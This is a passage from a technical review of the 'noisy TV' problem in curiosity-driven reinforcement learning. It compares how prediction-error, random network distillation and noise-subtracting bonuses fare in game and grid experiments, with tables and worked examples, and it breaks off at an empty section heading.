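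The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not how an agent learns it. A learner that has just received 49.5 for walking up to the screen, and would lose 50 at once by walking away, may take a long time to discover that staying loses just as much in the long run. The rewards also don't fully cancel when an episode ends early. After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, the final potential still counts for 13% of its value, so an agent that finishes in front of the static keeps about 6.7.

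Lidayan and colleagues saw the loss of guidance in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to build up speed by first driving up the slope opposite the goal. A raw bonus for distance from the bottom helped the car climb early in training, but the car eventually learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus. Using the same distance as a potential removed this behaviour, but the car learned no faster than with no bonus. They suggest that this was because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back.

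They succeeded with a potential that never falls, the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, slightly smoothed. With it, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it. They also proved a guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning with episodes that end. If the potential has an upper limit and never decreases during training, it eventually almost stops growing. From then on, the policy that maximises the combined reward is almost as good at the task as the best one.

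Prediction error does not satisfy this condition, because it rises and falls with whatever the agent has just seen. Lidayan and colleagues therefore propose splitting the curiosity bonus into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, much like random network distillation, and it draws the agent towards unusual states without changing which policy is best. The other is the best accuracy that the learning model has achieved so far on a fixed set of transitions. Static cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the agent cannot keep earning reward by watching the television. The designer can occasionally replace the fixed model and the transitions between episodes. But someone has to choose the transitions, and the second potential rewards progress only on those.

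## What happens when a noise source is put in front of a curious agent?

In experiments, noise has trapped some curious agents completely, slowed others and barely harmed a few. The result depends on what the agent predicts, whether its own actions cause the noise, and whether the noise keeps producing observations new to the agent. Unlike the ideal agents in the proofs, these agents learn with neural networks or simple tables, so their learning method, as well as their reward, can make them fail.

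### Noise that the agent does not cause

Pathak and colleagues wanted a bonus that wouldn't reward an agent for watching leaves move in a breeze. They sorted everything that can change an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it, like the leaves. A good bonus should cover only the first two groups.

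Their method starts with a network φ that turns each screen into 288 numbers, its features. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took in between:

guessed action = g(φ(x), φ(x′))

The two networks train together to improve this guess. The forward model then predicts φ(x′) from φ(x) and the action, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction.

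Suppose the agent turns left. The walls slide to the right across its screen, so the position of a wall's edge before and after the turn reveals the action, while the brightness of a pixel of static does not. Training therefore doesn't push φ to encode the static, and if φ drops it, the forward model never has to predict it.

The filter has two weaknesses even when the agent has no remote control. First, training doesn't penalize φ for keeping static, so some of the static that a new network's random weights let through may remain. Second, the filter can drop too much. Another driver's vehicle doesn't help to identify the agent's own action, so training does little to make φ keep it, although Pathak and colleagues wanted the bonus to cover it. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues noted that such features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

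Pathak and colleagues tested the filter on the nine-room Doom map, with the agent starting 270 steps from the vest. They filled a fixed region covering 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with action-based features reached a perfect score, although the caption to the learning curves describes it as succeeding "most of the times". A second agent, which had the same design but predicted raw pixels, learned the task about as quickly as the first without noise but did much worse with it. Each agent had three runs.

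This noise was always on the screen, so the agent could neither approach it nor leave it, and the pixel agent failed for some reason other than being drawn to a television. The noise covered about 700 of the pixels on each 42 × 42 screen. If each noisy pixel took a random brightness between 0 and 1, the noise added about 59 to the squared error at every step, give or take 2. The variation could hide the small differences in error that mark an unfamiliar corridor. The constant part could also do harm, because finding the vest ended the attempt and so stopped the reward from the noise. Pathak and colleagues did not investigate which of these mattered.

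When random numbers from three different distributions replaced the curiosity bonus, no agent reached the vest, which ruled out the possibility that just any fluctuating bonus would help.

A larger test gave a less favourable result. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) ran Pathak's curiosity module in DMLab, a set of 3D environments that generates a new maze for every attempt. They covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a simulated television and ran each method 30 times. They compared an agent with no bonus, one with the curiosity bonus using action-based features, and one with their own reachability bonus, which is given only for observations more than a few steps away from anything the agent remembers from the current attempt. Each time an agent reached the goal, it scored 10 points and started again from a new place. In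 the harder mazes, the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

| Mazes and agent | No television | Static, always changing | Static, changes on a button press | One of 30 pictures, changes on a button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, no bonus | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Easier, curiosity bonus | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Easier, reachability bonus | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
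| Harder, no bonus | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Harder, curiosity bonus | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Harder, reachability bonus | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 16.8 |

In the easier mazes, static that the agent could not influence lowered the score of the agent without a curiosity bonus by 57%. Since that agent has no bonus for the static to affect, the static must have made it harder to learn a policy from the screen. The curious agent's score fell only somewhat more, by 68%. The harder mazes better separate this effect from the effect on curiosity. There, the same static did not change the score of the agent without a bonus, but the curious agent's score fell from 11.2 to 6.0, and it lost its advantage.

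The curious agent scored almost the same with the uncontrolled static as with the button-press version. If the action-based features had filtered out the uncontrolled static, it should have hurt the agent much less than the button-press version did. This suggests that the filter is less reliable in mazes that change all the time, though it doesn't refute Pathak's result, which came from a single fixed map with one goal. Savinov and colleagues report scores for these tests but no measurements of the bonus, so they can't show how much static got through the features.

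### Noise that the agent can trigger

The filter fails when the agent has a remote control. A new picture on the television is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages φ to keep information about the picture.

Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could also move forward, look 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. The researchers tried both the action-based features and the output of a network with fixed random weights. Random features aren't trained to filter anything out, so they keep some information from any picture.

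In this maze, the television drastically slowed both agents' learning but did not always trap them permanently. In some long runs they still ended up reaching the goal consistently, as they typically had without it. Burda and colleagues show this in learning curves without giving numbers, and they do not explain the successful runs. A learning agent keeps choosing some actions at random, so a longer run probably gave it more chances to wander away from the screen and come across the goal.

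The researchers had not seen the problem in their games, but the study's 54 environments also include the maze with the television. One game, Pong, did develop its own source of randomness. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies became so long that the game emulator reached an internal limit, stopped responding to the agents and began to cycle through random background colours. Burda and colleagues treat this as a fault in the emulator.

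*Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports results for a simpler case, a version of the Mountain Car problem with continuous controls. The agent had an extra control, and whenever it set this above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers instead of the car's true position and speed. Over five runs, an agent with action-based features visited an average of 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed without the noise, and 12.8% with it. Of the seven methods tested, it was among the best without noise and the worst with it.

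Curiosity probably didn't cause all of this drop. An agent that set the additional control at random would freeze the car about half the time, and the comparison didn't include an agent without a bonus to measure how much coverage is lost that way. But freezing reduces coverage equally for every method, and the car with action-based features lost 86% of its coverage, while the next worst lost 64% and most of the others lost far less.

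Savinov and colleagues found an action-triggered trap that they hadn't designed. DMLab's standard set of nine actions includes firing a weapon, and they kept that action because earlier researchers had. In mazes where the task reward was rare, the agent with the curiosity bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. When they removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered, the agent without a bonus scored 191, the curious agent 72 and the agent with the reachability bonus 475. The view after a shot is only one step away from the view before it, so the reachability bonus gives no reward for firing.

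Removing the firing action raised the curious agent's coverage only to 87, while the agent without a bonus reached 217. From videos of the runs, Savinov and colleagues suspected that the curious agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view the most. Each attempt used a new maze, so the model could never finish learning the textures, even though they were not random from one step to the next. The agent behaved much as it did in front of noise, although here the cause was a view that was hard to predict rather than random.

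### Sticky actions and a fixed target

Two months after the large-scale study, part of the same team did find the problem in a game. In their October 2018 experiments on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues used sticky actions, which means that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. Researchers recommend this setting because Atari games are otherwise deterministic, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The August study does not mention sticky actions in its description of the games.

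Burda and colleagues blamed these repeats for the back-and-forth movement between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge described earlier. If a single repeat decides which room appears next, the noise term p(1 − p) · ‖A − B‖² is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 times the squared difference between the two screens. A fair coin toss between the same two rooms would give the largest possible value, 0.25 times the squared difference, so the noise reward at the room boundary is three quarters of that maximum.

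RND avoids this by rewarding the error in the copying task described earlier. A predictor f̂ trains to copy a frozen random network f, the target, and both receive the current observation x:

r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

A forward model has to predict which screen will come next, whereas the RND predictor is given that screen and only has to predict the target network's output for it. If a coin toss turns a 200-pixel screen entirely black or entirely white, the forward model's bonus stays at 50 forever, while RND's bonus falls towards zero as its predictor learns the target's output for each of the two screens. Similarly, at the boundary between two rooms, the agent sees one of two familiar screens, and RND gives no bonus for either once its predictor has learned both.

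To compare the two bonuses fairly, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task. In one version, the predictor saw the current screen and the action, and predicted the target's output for the next screen. In the other, it saw the next screen itself. The table gives the final average scores after about 2 billion frames of training.

| Game | No bonus | Forward model's error | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
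| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did worse with the forward-model bonus than with no bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar back-and-forth behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. But in Venture, the forward-model bonus raised the agent's score from 0 to 1,712, almost as high as RND's, under the same sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. Randomness in the controls therefore doesn't trap an agent by itself. The trap also requires a place where a repeated action makes a large difference to what the agent sees next.

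Sticky actions probably caused the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, but the evidence is mainly the agent's behaviour and the large gap between two otherwise identical agents. Burda and colleagues watched the trained agent oscillate and gave a mechanism that fits, but they don't report training the same agent without sticky actions. The August study offers a rough substitute for that test. One of its agents, trained on the game score and a forward-model bonus, explored 10 rooms, but it trained for only 100 million frames and gave the bonus a much smaller weight, so sticky actions are only one of several differences.

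Any bonus that depends only on the current observation avoids this kind of noise. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on a network's error in compressing and rebuilding the current screen. With this bonus, the agent scored lower than with RND but higher than with no bonus.

Once RND agents had collected all the points they could get reliably, they often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the predictor's error stays high because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This lasting attraction to rare observations doesn't require any randomness.

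### Where noise still reaches random network distillation

OpenAI announced that these design choices made RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". That holds when the noise chooses among a limited number of screens. With true static, the predictor almost never sees the same frame twice, because a 200-pixel screen has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns. It can then match the target's output only by generalising from other frames.

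In principle, the predictor in random network distillation (RND) could learn to copy its fixed target on every possible input, including static. If the target were a sum of the pixels with fixed weights, about 200 different frames would be enough to work it out completely. Real target networks are more complicated, and ordinary training teaches the predictor to match them only near the examples it has seen. Burda and colleagues relied on this limit to answer the objection that a perfect copy would leave no bonus for new rooms. But the same limit may also keep the bonus high for new static. Of the four causes of prediction error, RND removes the randomness of the target, but static still leaves it with too few similar examples and imperfect training.

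*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a small grid with a noisy television room, where the noise raised the number of distinct states to 371. An RND agent reached the goal in 90% of attempts without the noise, and its success rate fell by about 11% with it. The success rate of an agent trained with SGCRL, a method for reaching a given goal, fell by about 8%. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent, and visited 91% of all the states, compared with 36% for the SGCRL agent. The noise distracted the RND agent, but there were few enough noisy states for it to become familiar with nearly all of them, and it still usually reached the goal.

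In the Mountain Car test, where the random numbers were different each time, RND's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. This was a much smaller drop than that of the agent with action-based features, though RND's coverage also started lower. RND failed most clearly in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, where it received each frame of static directly.

### Nine agents on one grid

Bhaskara and Wang compared several bonuses using the same world, forward model and simple learner. The world is a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Static fills the right half, and each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern that is a shifted copy of its neighbours' patterns. The agent starts at the boundary, just inside the noisy half, and takes 35,000 steps. The model learns to predict the pixels from the cell's row and column. Every result is an average over five runs.

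The measure is the model's error on the 450 learnable cells. Lower is better, and guessing medium grey gives about 7.07. The last column of the table shows the share of the final 5,000 steps that the agent spent in the learnable half.

| Reward | Final error | Standard deviation | Steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | 0.15 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 0.21 | 1.3% |
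| Visit counts | 5.59 | 0.79 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 0.40 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 0.38 | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 | 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Learned baseline, table | 1.91 | 0.07 | 32.0% |
| Learned baseline, network | 1.86 | 0.08 | 70.9% |
| True noise floor subtracted | 1.74 | 0.06 | 95.3% |

**Raw prediction error and RND on the pixels.** Both agents ended up in the noise, but RND got there more slowly. It spent 22.3% of its early steps in the learnable half, twice as many as the agent with the raw error. The raw-error agent preferred the noise because it could not predict the next frame. The RND agent preferred it because every visit brought a new pattern, whereas the learnable half contains only 450 patterns, which its predictor could learn.

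When RND received the agent's row and column instead of the pixels, its input contained no noise. There are only 900 positions, so the bonus faded everywhere at about the same rate and worked like a visit count. The agent split its time almost equally between the halves because it could not tell that one of them contained nothing to learn.

**Visit counts.** This agent received a reward of 1/√N for its Nth visit to a cell. It should behave much like RND on the position, but its error was 5.59, more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang explain that the bonus draws the agent to noisy cells as strongly as to learnable ones, which dilutes the learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent spent more time in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, yet its error was more than twice that agent's.

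A more likely cause is that the learner divides each bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonuses vary, while starting every cell at a value of 3.0. If the agent has visited each cell in one area about 25 times, the bonus there is about 0.2, and if the bonuses vary by only 0.04, dividing gives 5. The familiar cells then look better than the unvisited ones, which are still at 3.0, so the agent stays where it is. The published figures can't confirm this because they give the share of time the agent spent in the learnable half, but not how many of its 450 cells it visited. Still, this explanation would fit the large differences between runs and the fact that the error stopped falling after step 14,000.

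**One-step learning progress** rewards the agent with the model's error on a frame before training on it, minus its error on the same frame afterwards. Static still earns a reward under this rule. Suppose each training step moves the model's guess 1% of the way towards the latest frame. In front of static, the error drops from 7.07 to 7.00, so the agent earns 0.07. It earns the same on the next frame, although the model has learned nothing that helps predict it. A fixed pattern earns more while the model is learning it, because successive steps push the guess in the same direction, but nothing once the model knows it. The agent was therefore less attracted to noise than one rewarded with the raw error, but it remained attracted to it.

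Bhaskara and Wang stress how much this reward varies from step to step. Their learner also replaced negative rewards with zero, so unlucky frames could not cancel lucky ones. The 1991 system that Schmidhuber tested instead compared two estimates of the expected error from a separate network, so this result is weak evidence of how that system would have done.

An agent that moved randomly, without any reward, ended with a lower error than four of the curious agents. Random movement covers this grid easily because there are no walls inside it and the agent starts next to the learnable half. About half of the agent's moves are sideways, so after n steps it has typically drifted about √(n/2) columns. Drifting 15 columns, the width of one half, takes about 450 steps, and the agent has 35,000, nearly 80 times as many. On average, it visits each cell about 39 times. The shifted patterns also help,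 because learning one cell helps the model predict the next.

Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement would do much worse in a maze where the agent has to travel a long way through corridors. In the 2018 study's nine-room maze, agents with only the goal reward never reached the goal, which supports this point. But in Savinov's mazes without task rewards, the agent without a bonus also covered more ground than the curious one.

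**Learned baseline.** The two best realistic agents subtract an estimate of the noise floor from the prediction error. A small network or a table learns this estimate during exploration (the next section explains how). The network version reached an error of 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the position, and came within 7% of an agent that knew the true noise floor in advance.

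Only the comparison between the learned baseline and random movement is clear-cut, because the baseline's worst run (1.98) was better than the best run with random movement (2.03). The other differences in the table could be chance. RND on the position beat random movement only because one random-movement run ended at 3.08. Without that run, random movement would have averaged 2.17 and come out slightly ahead. One-step learning progress did worse than random movement on average, but the two sets of runs overlapped.

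Clever exploration also improved little on random movement in this grid. Guessing grey gives an error of 7.07, and even perfect knowledge of the noise floor only lowered it to 1.74. Random movement achieved 89% of that reduction. Good agents differed from bad ones here mostly because they stayed out of the trap.

### How far small tests can go

A test built around a noise source can show that a bonus fails and why. Bhaskara and Wang gave every agent the same starting point, model and learner, so any difference in the results must come from the reward or from how the learner handles it. The work ran on a laptop, which allowed five runs of nine methods and a comparison with the true noise floor, which nobody could supply for Montezuma's Revenge.

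A test like this doesn't measure how often the failure happens elsewhere. Half of this grid is noise, and the agent starts in that half. The setup isn't meant to represent a typical environment, and the results would be quite different with one noisy cell in a corner, or with walls. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that they have not tested their method on complex observations such as game screens.

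The ranking of the methods doesn't transfer easily either. The exact visit counts and RND on the position reward nearly the same thing, yet their errors differ by a factor of 2.5, so details of the learner can matter as much as the choice of bonus. In the grid, the agent also navigates by row and column, so the static affects only its reward. In Savinov's mazes, the static was in the agent's view and more than halved the score of an agent with no curiosity. If only a curious agent had been tested with and without noise, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the bonus.

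Settings that nobody designed as a trap are better evidence of how often the problem occurs. Weapon fire in DMLab and room boundaries in Montezuma's Revenge both trapped curious agents under standard rules. In the August 2018 study, the researchers noticed no case in 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros., but they were judging by game scores and videos. Some of their curious agents did worse than random play. The researchers attributed this to poor exploration or to scores unrelated to exploration, but did not check those games for a source of noise.

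## Can the noise be estimated and subtracted?

The noise can be partly estimated and subtracted. Four proposed methods try to remove the random part of the prediction error, and in tests each kept an agent exploring where the raw error trapped it or slowed it badly. But the agent has to learn the size of the noise from its own errors, which also come from what the model has not learned yet. Separating these two sources of error is hardest early in training, when the agent most needs to know where to explore.

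### Predicting the variance

A forward model normally outputs one guess for each number in the next observation. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave theirs a second output, a variance, which estimates how far off the guess will be on average. They call the result an aleatoric mapping agent (AMA). Its reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

r_intrinsic = (1/D) · Σⱼ [(x′ⱼ − fⱼ)² − η · vⱼ]

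Here D is the number of values in the observation, fⱼ is the prediction for the jth value, vⱼ is its predicted variance, and η is a weight the designer chooses.

Nobody gives the network the correct variances. It learns them by minimising a loss, which for a single number is

loss = (x′ − f)² / 2v + (λ/2) · log v

A large v shrinks the first term, so the model can reduce an error's effect on the loss by predicting that the number is noisy. The second term rises with v, so predicting more noise also adds to the loss. With λ = 1, the loss is the surprisal under a Gaussian distribution, apart from a constant. Achiam and Sastry had rewarded the agent with this surprisal itself, including the part due to noise.

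If the average squared error is s, the loss is smallest at v = s/λ. For static, the model guesses grey and s is 0.25 per pixel. With λ = 1 the predicted variance also becomes 0.25, and with η = 1 the average reward falls to zero. This doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve, since v settles at the average squared error whatever the distribution. In general, a settled model pays the agent

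s − η · s/λ = s · (1 − η/λ)

so the noise disappears from the reward only if η is at least as large as λ. If η is larger, the agent loses reward by watching noise.

In the digit test, where each 1 came before a random digit from 2 to 9, the network learned a high variance for most of the second image. Its reward for the random pairs fell to the same level as for the identical pairs.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, a later version of the same paper, reports tests with agents that act. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Over five runs, the raw-error and AMA agents visited similar numbers of states when this action did nothing. With the noise, the raw-error agent visited far fewer states, while the AMA agent was almost unaffected. RND also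 did badly.

The researchers then added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and trained the agents on the bonus alone. RND and Pathak's action-based features did better than AMA, which predicts raw pixels, in the games without this action, but AMA did much better than all the others once it was added. AMA also kept exploring in Mario when random pixels replaced the photographs.

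The next table shows how the results depend on the two settings. The Mario figures are the greatest distance reached, and the grid figures are the new states found by one of 16 parallel agents. The middle column gives the share of the noise that should remain in the reward according to the formula above.

| Test | η | λ | Share of noise left | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
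| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| Grid rooms | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |
| Grid rooms | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| Grid rooms | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| Grid rooms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Grid rooms | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |

In Mario, the noise hurt the agent only in the two rows where the share is positive. One of those rows also has by far the best result without noise, so subtracting variance may reduce exploration somewhat when there is no noise.

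The grid rooms needed a much stronger subtraction. With a share of exactly zero, the agent found 85 new states without noise and 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the grid observations are mostly empty, so the network tends to predict little variance. They also replaced negative rewards with zero in this test, which probably made the problem worse because quiet frames could no longer cancel noisy ones.

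They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player robs banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the player leaves and re-enters, and the dynamite the player drops explodes at unpredictable moments. An agent with action-based features went in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. The same agent avoided this trap when its model also predicted variances. The pixel version of AMA learned to rob nothing, so the police didn't chase it as it drove round the maze. Two of its five runs covered the maze well, two covered it extremely well, and in the other the agent stopped exploring.

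These tests did not include sticky actions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argued that an agent can't trap itself with randomness that does not depend on its policy. Burda's agent at the room boundary in Montezuma's Revenge is a counterexample, because it could choose to stand where a repeated action mattered.

### When ignorance passes for noise

The predicted variance settles at the average squared error, which includes error the model could remove by learning. Suppose the agent finds a poster of black and white pixels. The model first guesses grey, so its squared error is 0.25 per pixel, the same as for static. If the variance output reaches 0.25 before the pixel predictions improve, the reward is zero even though the agent still has the whole poster to learn.

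The loss also makes this harder to undo. It divides the error by v, so each example corrects the guess by an amount proportional to (x′ − f)/v. A variance of 0.25 makes this correction 25 times smaller than a variance of 0.01 would. When the guess improves, the error falls below the predicted variance, and the reward is negative until the predicted variance falls too, so the agent loses reward when it is learning the most.

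Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that AMA may not remove exactly the random part of the error, and that its predicted variances can become less reliable the further the agent travels into new territory. They think the randomness in the agent's choices made up for some misleading rewards, as did replacing negative rewards with zero in the grid rooms.

Results from other researchers suggest that the problem is real. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that in Mountain Car, AMA covered 33.0% of the combinations of position and speed even without noise, the least of seven methods. With noise, its coverage fell to 13.2%. In the digit test, AMA's rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal only after about 400 training steps, so an agent would have preferred the random pairs at first. The researchers were testing a competing method, and they did not check whether excessive variances caused AMA's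 low coverage.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang derive their reward from a different starting point, the improvement of the whole model. Suppose that at every step the agent earned the total drop in error over all the transitions it has visited so far:

reward at step t = Σ over all visits up to t of (error before update t − error after update t)

This would reward what a designer wants from exploration, but testing the model on the whole history after every step would take more than 600 million predictions over 35,000 steps.

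With a rearrangement, this takes little computation. In the table below, an agent visits transition A, then B, then a screen of static. Each column gives the model's error after one more update.

| Transition | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, visited at step 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B, visited at step 2 | – | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Static, visited at step 3 | – | – | 7 | 7 |

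Update 1 lowers the error on A by 4. Update 2 lowers the errors on A and B by 3 each, and update 3 lowers them by 1 each. The three rewards are therefore 4, 6 and 2, or 12 in total. Reading along the rows gives the same total. A's error falls from 10 to 2, B's from 8 to 4, and the static's not at all, which gives 8 + 4 + 0 = 12. The intermediate errors cancel, so each visit can earn its whole contribution at once:

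r_intrinsic = error now − error at the end of training

The two totals are equal only if the agent does not discount later rewards. With a discount factor below 1, the rearranged sum is larger than the original. Bhaskara and Wang assume no discounting only for the derivation and allow any discount factor in the learning algorithm.

The final error is unknown during training, so the agent must estimate it. This estimate is called the baseline, and older curiosity rewards correspond to particular baselines. A baseline of zero assumes that the model will eventually predict everything, and makes the reward equal to the raw prediction error. A baseline equal to the error on the same observation right after one update makes the reward one-step learning progress. That estimate is noisy because it uses a single observation, and it is close to the final error only when the model has almost finished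 learning.

Their method, Curiosity-Critic, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. At each step:

1. The forward model makes its prediction, and the agent records the error.
2. The forward model trains on the new observation.
3. The agent measures the error on that observation again.
4. The critic trains to predict this second error from the state and action.
5. The reward is the first error minus the critic's prediction.

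The critic's task is easier than the forward model's because it predicts one number instead of 200 pixels. Each visit also improves its estimates for many places. In the grid world that was half static, its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 of the 35,000 steps. In the earlier comparison of nine agents, this was accurate enough for the agent to perform almost as well as one that was given the noise floor in advance.

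A correct baseline would still leave some reward for static while the model learns that the static's average is grey. In the earlier table of squared errors, subtracting the noise of 50 leaves 50, 25, 5 and 0.5 for the static after 0, 1, 9 and 99 frames, compared with 100, 25, 1 and 0.01 for the poster.

The weakness is in step 4. The critic trains on the error just after an update, which is the final error only for things the model can't learn any further. Suppose a fixed pattern has an error of 7 now, 6.8 just after an update, and zero in the end. The derivation gives a reward of 7 for a visit, but a critic that accurately predicts the error after the update leaves a reward of only 0.2. So this method also mistakes learnable error for noise. In Bhaskara and Wang's measurements, the critic's estimate for learnable cells rose for the first 500 steps or so and fell only as the forward model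 improved.

Bhaskara and Wang point out that underestimates of the noise correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise of a place, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data about it. If the critic overestimates the noise, the agent gets no reward there and has no reason to go back and collect the data that would correct the error. In the grid world, the random 30% of the agent's moves and the critic's ability to generalise from neighbouring cells probably limited the damage. Both would help less in a maze with long corridors. They regard the best way to estimate the baseline as an open question.

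### Rewarding the drop in error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces, also trains a second network on the forward model's errors. The reward, however, is the earlier error minus the current one:

r_intrinsic = g(x, a) − log MSE

MSE is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation. The second network, g, predicts the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the model would have made in the same situation. The agent stores its recent errors in a short queue, of 100 or 128 entries in most of the tests, and regularly updates both networks. The reward is zero until the queue is full. Schmidhuber tested a similar design in 1991, with a separate module for expected error.

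Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic reward and LPM have opposite signs. Suppose the second network predicts an error of 6 in some room. If the actual error is 5 because the model has improved, LPM gives a positive reward, while the Curiosity-Critic reward is negative and is clipped to zero. If the error is 9 because the agent has found something unfamiliar, Curiosity-Critic gives a positive reward and LPM gives a penalty. An LPM agent therefore gets no reward for discovering a new room until its model has trained on data from there. Both rewards average about zero in front of static once the second network has learned to predict the error.

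Because LPM uses logarithms, its reward depends on the ratio between the errors. A drop from 100 to 25 gives the same reward as a drop from 0.01 to 0.0025, although the second drop may not visibly change the prediction. An agent could therefore keep getting a little reward for refining its predictions of a familiar wall.

The paper's main theorem compares the reward with information gain. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong everywhere, and then approximates the logarithm of the data's probability under a model as

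log p(data | model) = −c · log MSE(model) + constant

The reward in the theorem is the average log MSE over the models the agent considered possible beforehand, minus the log MSE of the best-fitting model. The theorem states that

reward ≥ information gain / c

and that, under a mild condition, one of the two is zero exactly when the other is.

The proof compares c times the reward with the information gain. The scaled reward is the log-probability of the data under the best model minus its average under the prior beliefs. The information gain is the average log-probability under the updated beliefs minus the logarithm of the average probability under the prior beliefs. The best model fits the data at least as well as the models do on average under the updated beliefs, so the first term of the scaled reward is at least as large. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm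 of the average, so the term subtracted is no larger. The scaled reward is therefore at least as large as the information gain.

The researchers describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that the reward is higher when information gain is higher. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it sets only a minimum for the reward. There is a counterexample with c = 1 and two possible models.

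| Beliefs before the data | Reward | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on a model with MSE 1, 1% on a model with MSE 10¹² | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| 50% on a model with MSE 1, 50% on a model with MSE 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.014 |

The agent in the top row receives more reward but learns less. Giving a very bad model even a small probability of being right raises the average log error a great deal, even though ruling that model out teaches the agent almost nothing.

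The theorem also describes a different quantity from the one the agent computes, because it averages over many candidate models, while LPM averages over the recent errors of a single forward model. The Gaussian assumption fails for random photographs, which the experiments used as noise. The researchers concede that the method is difficult to analyse without this assumption and rely on experiments instead.

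In the digit test, LPM's rewards for the identical and the random pairs both fell to zero after about 150 steps, compared with 400 for AMA. The maze test used a 3D world with three rooms and 2,176 states. One version had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one replaced the view with a random photograph when the agent stood idle. Over ten runs, LPM visited an average of 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise it visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by a method that rewards distance from remembered states.

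The Mountain Car results follow the same pattern. LPM's coverage fell from 76.5% to 67.0% when the researchers added noise, the smallest drop of the seven methods. Four of the other methods covered more than LPM without noise, and an ensemble of models covered 61.0% with noise, which is within the spread of LPM's five runs.

The researchers modified three Atari games so that two idle actions triggered a random photograph. LPM had the highest score in four of the six comparisons (three games, each with and without noise). The noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in Space Invaders without noise scored zero when the noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, LPM began to score after about 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million. LPM's intrinsic reward rose sharply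 at about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had not seen before, so waiting for the model to improve did not keep the agent from exploring there.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

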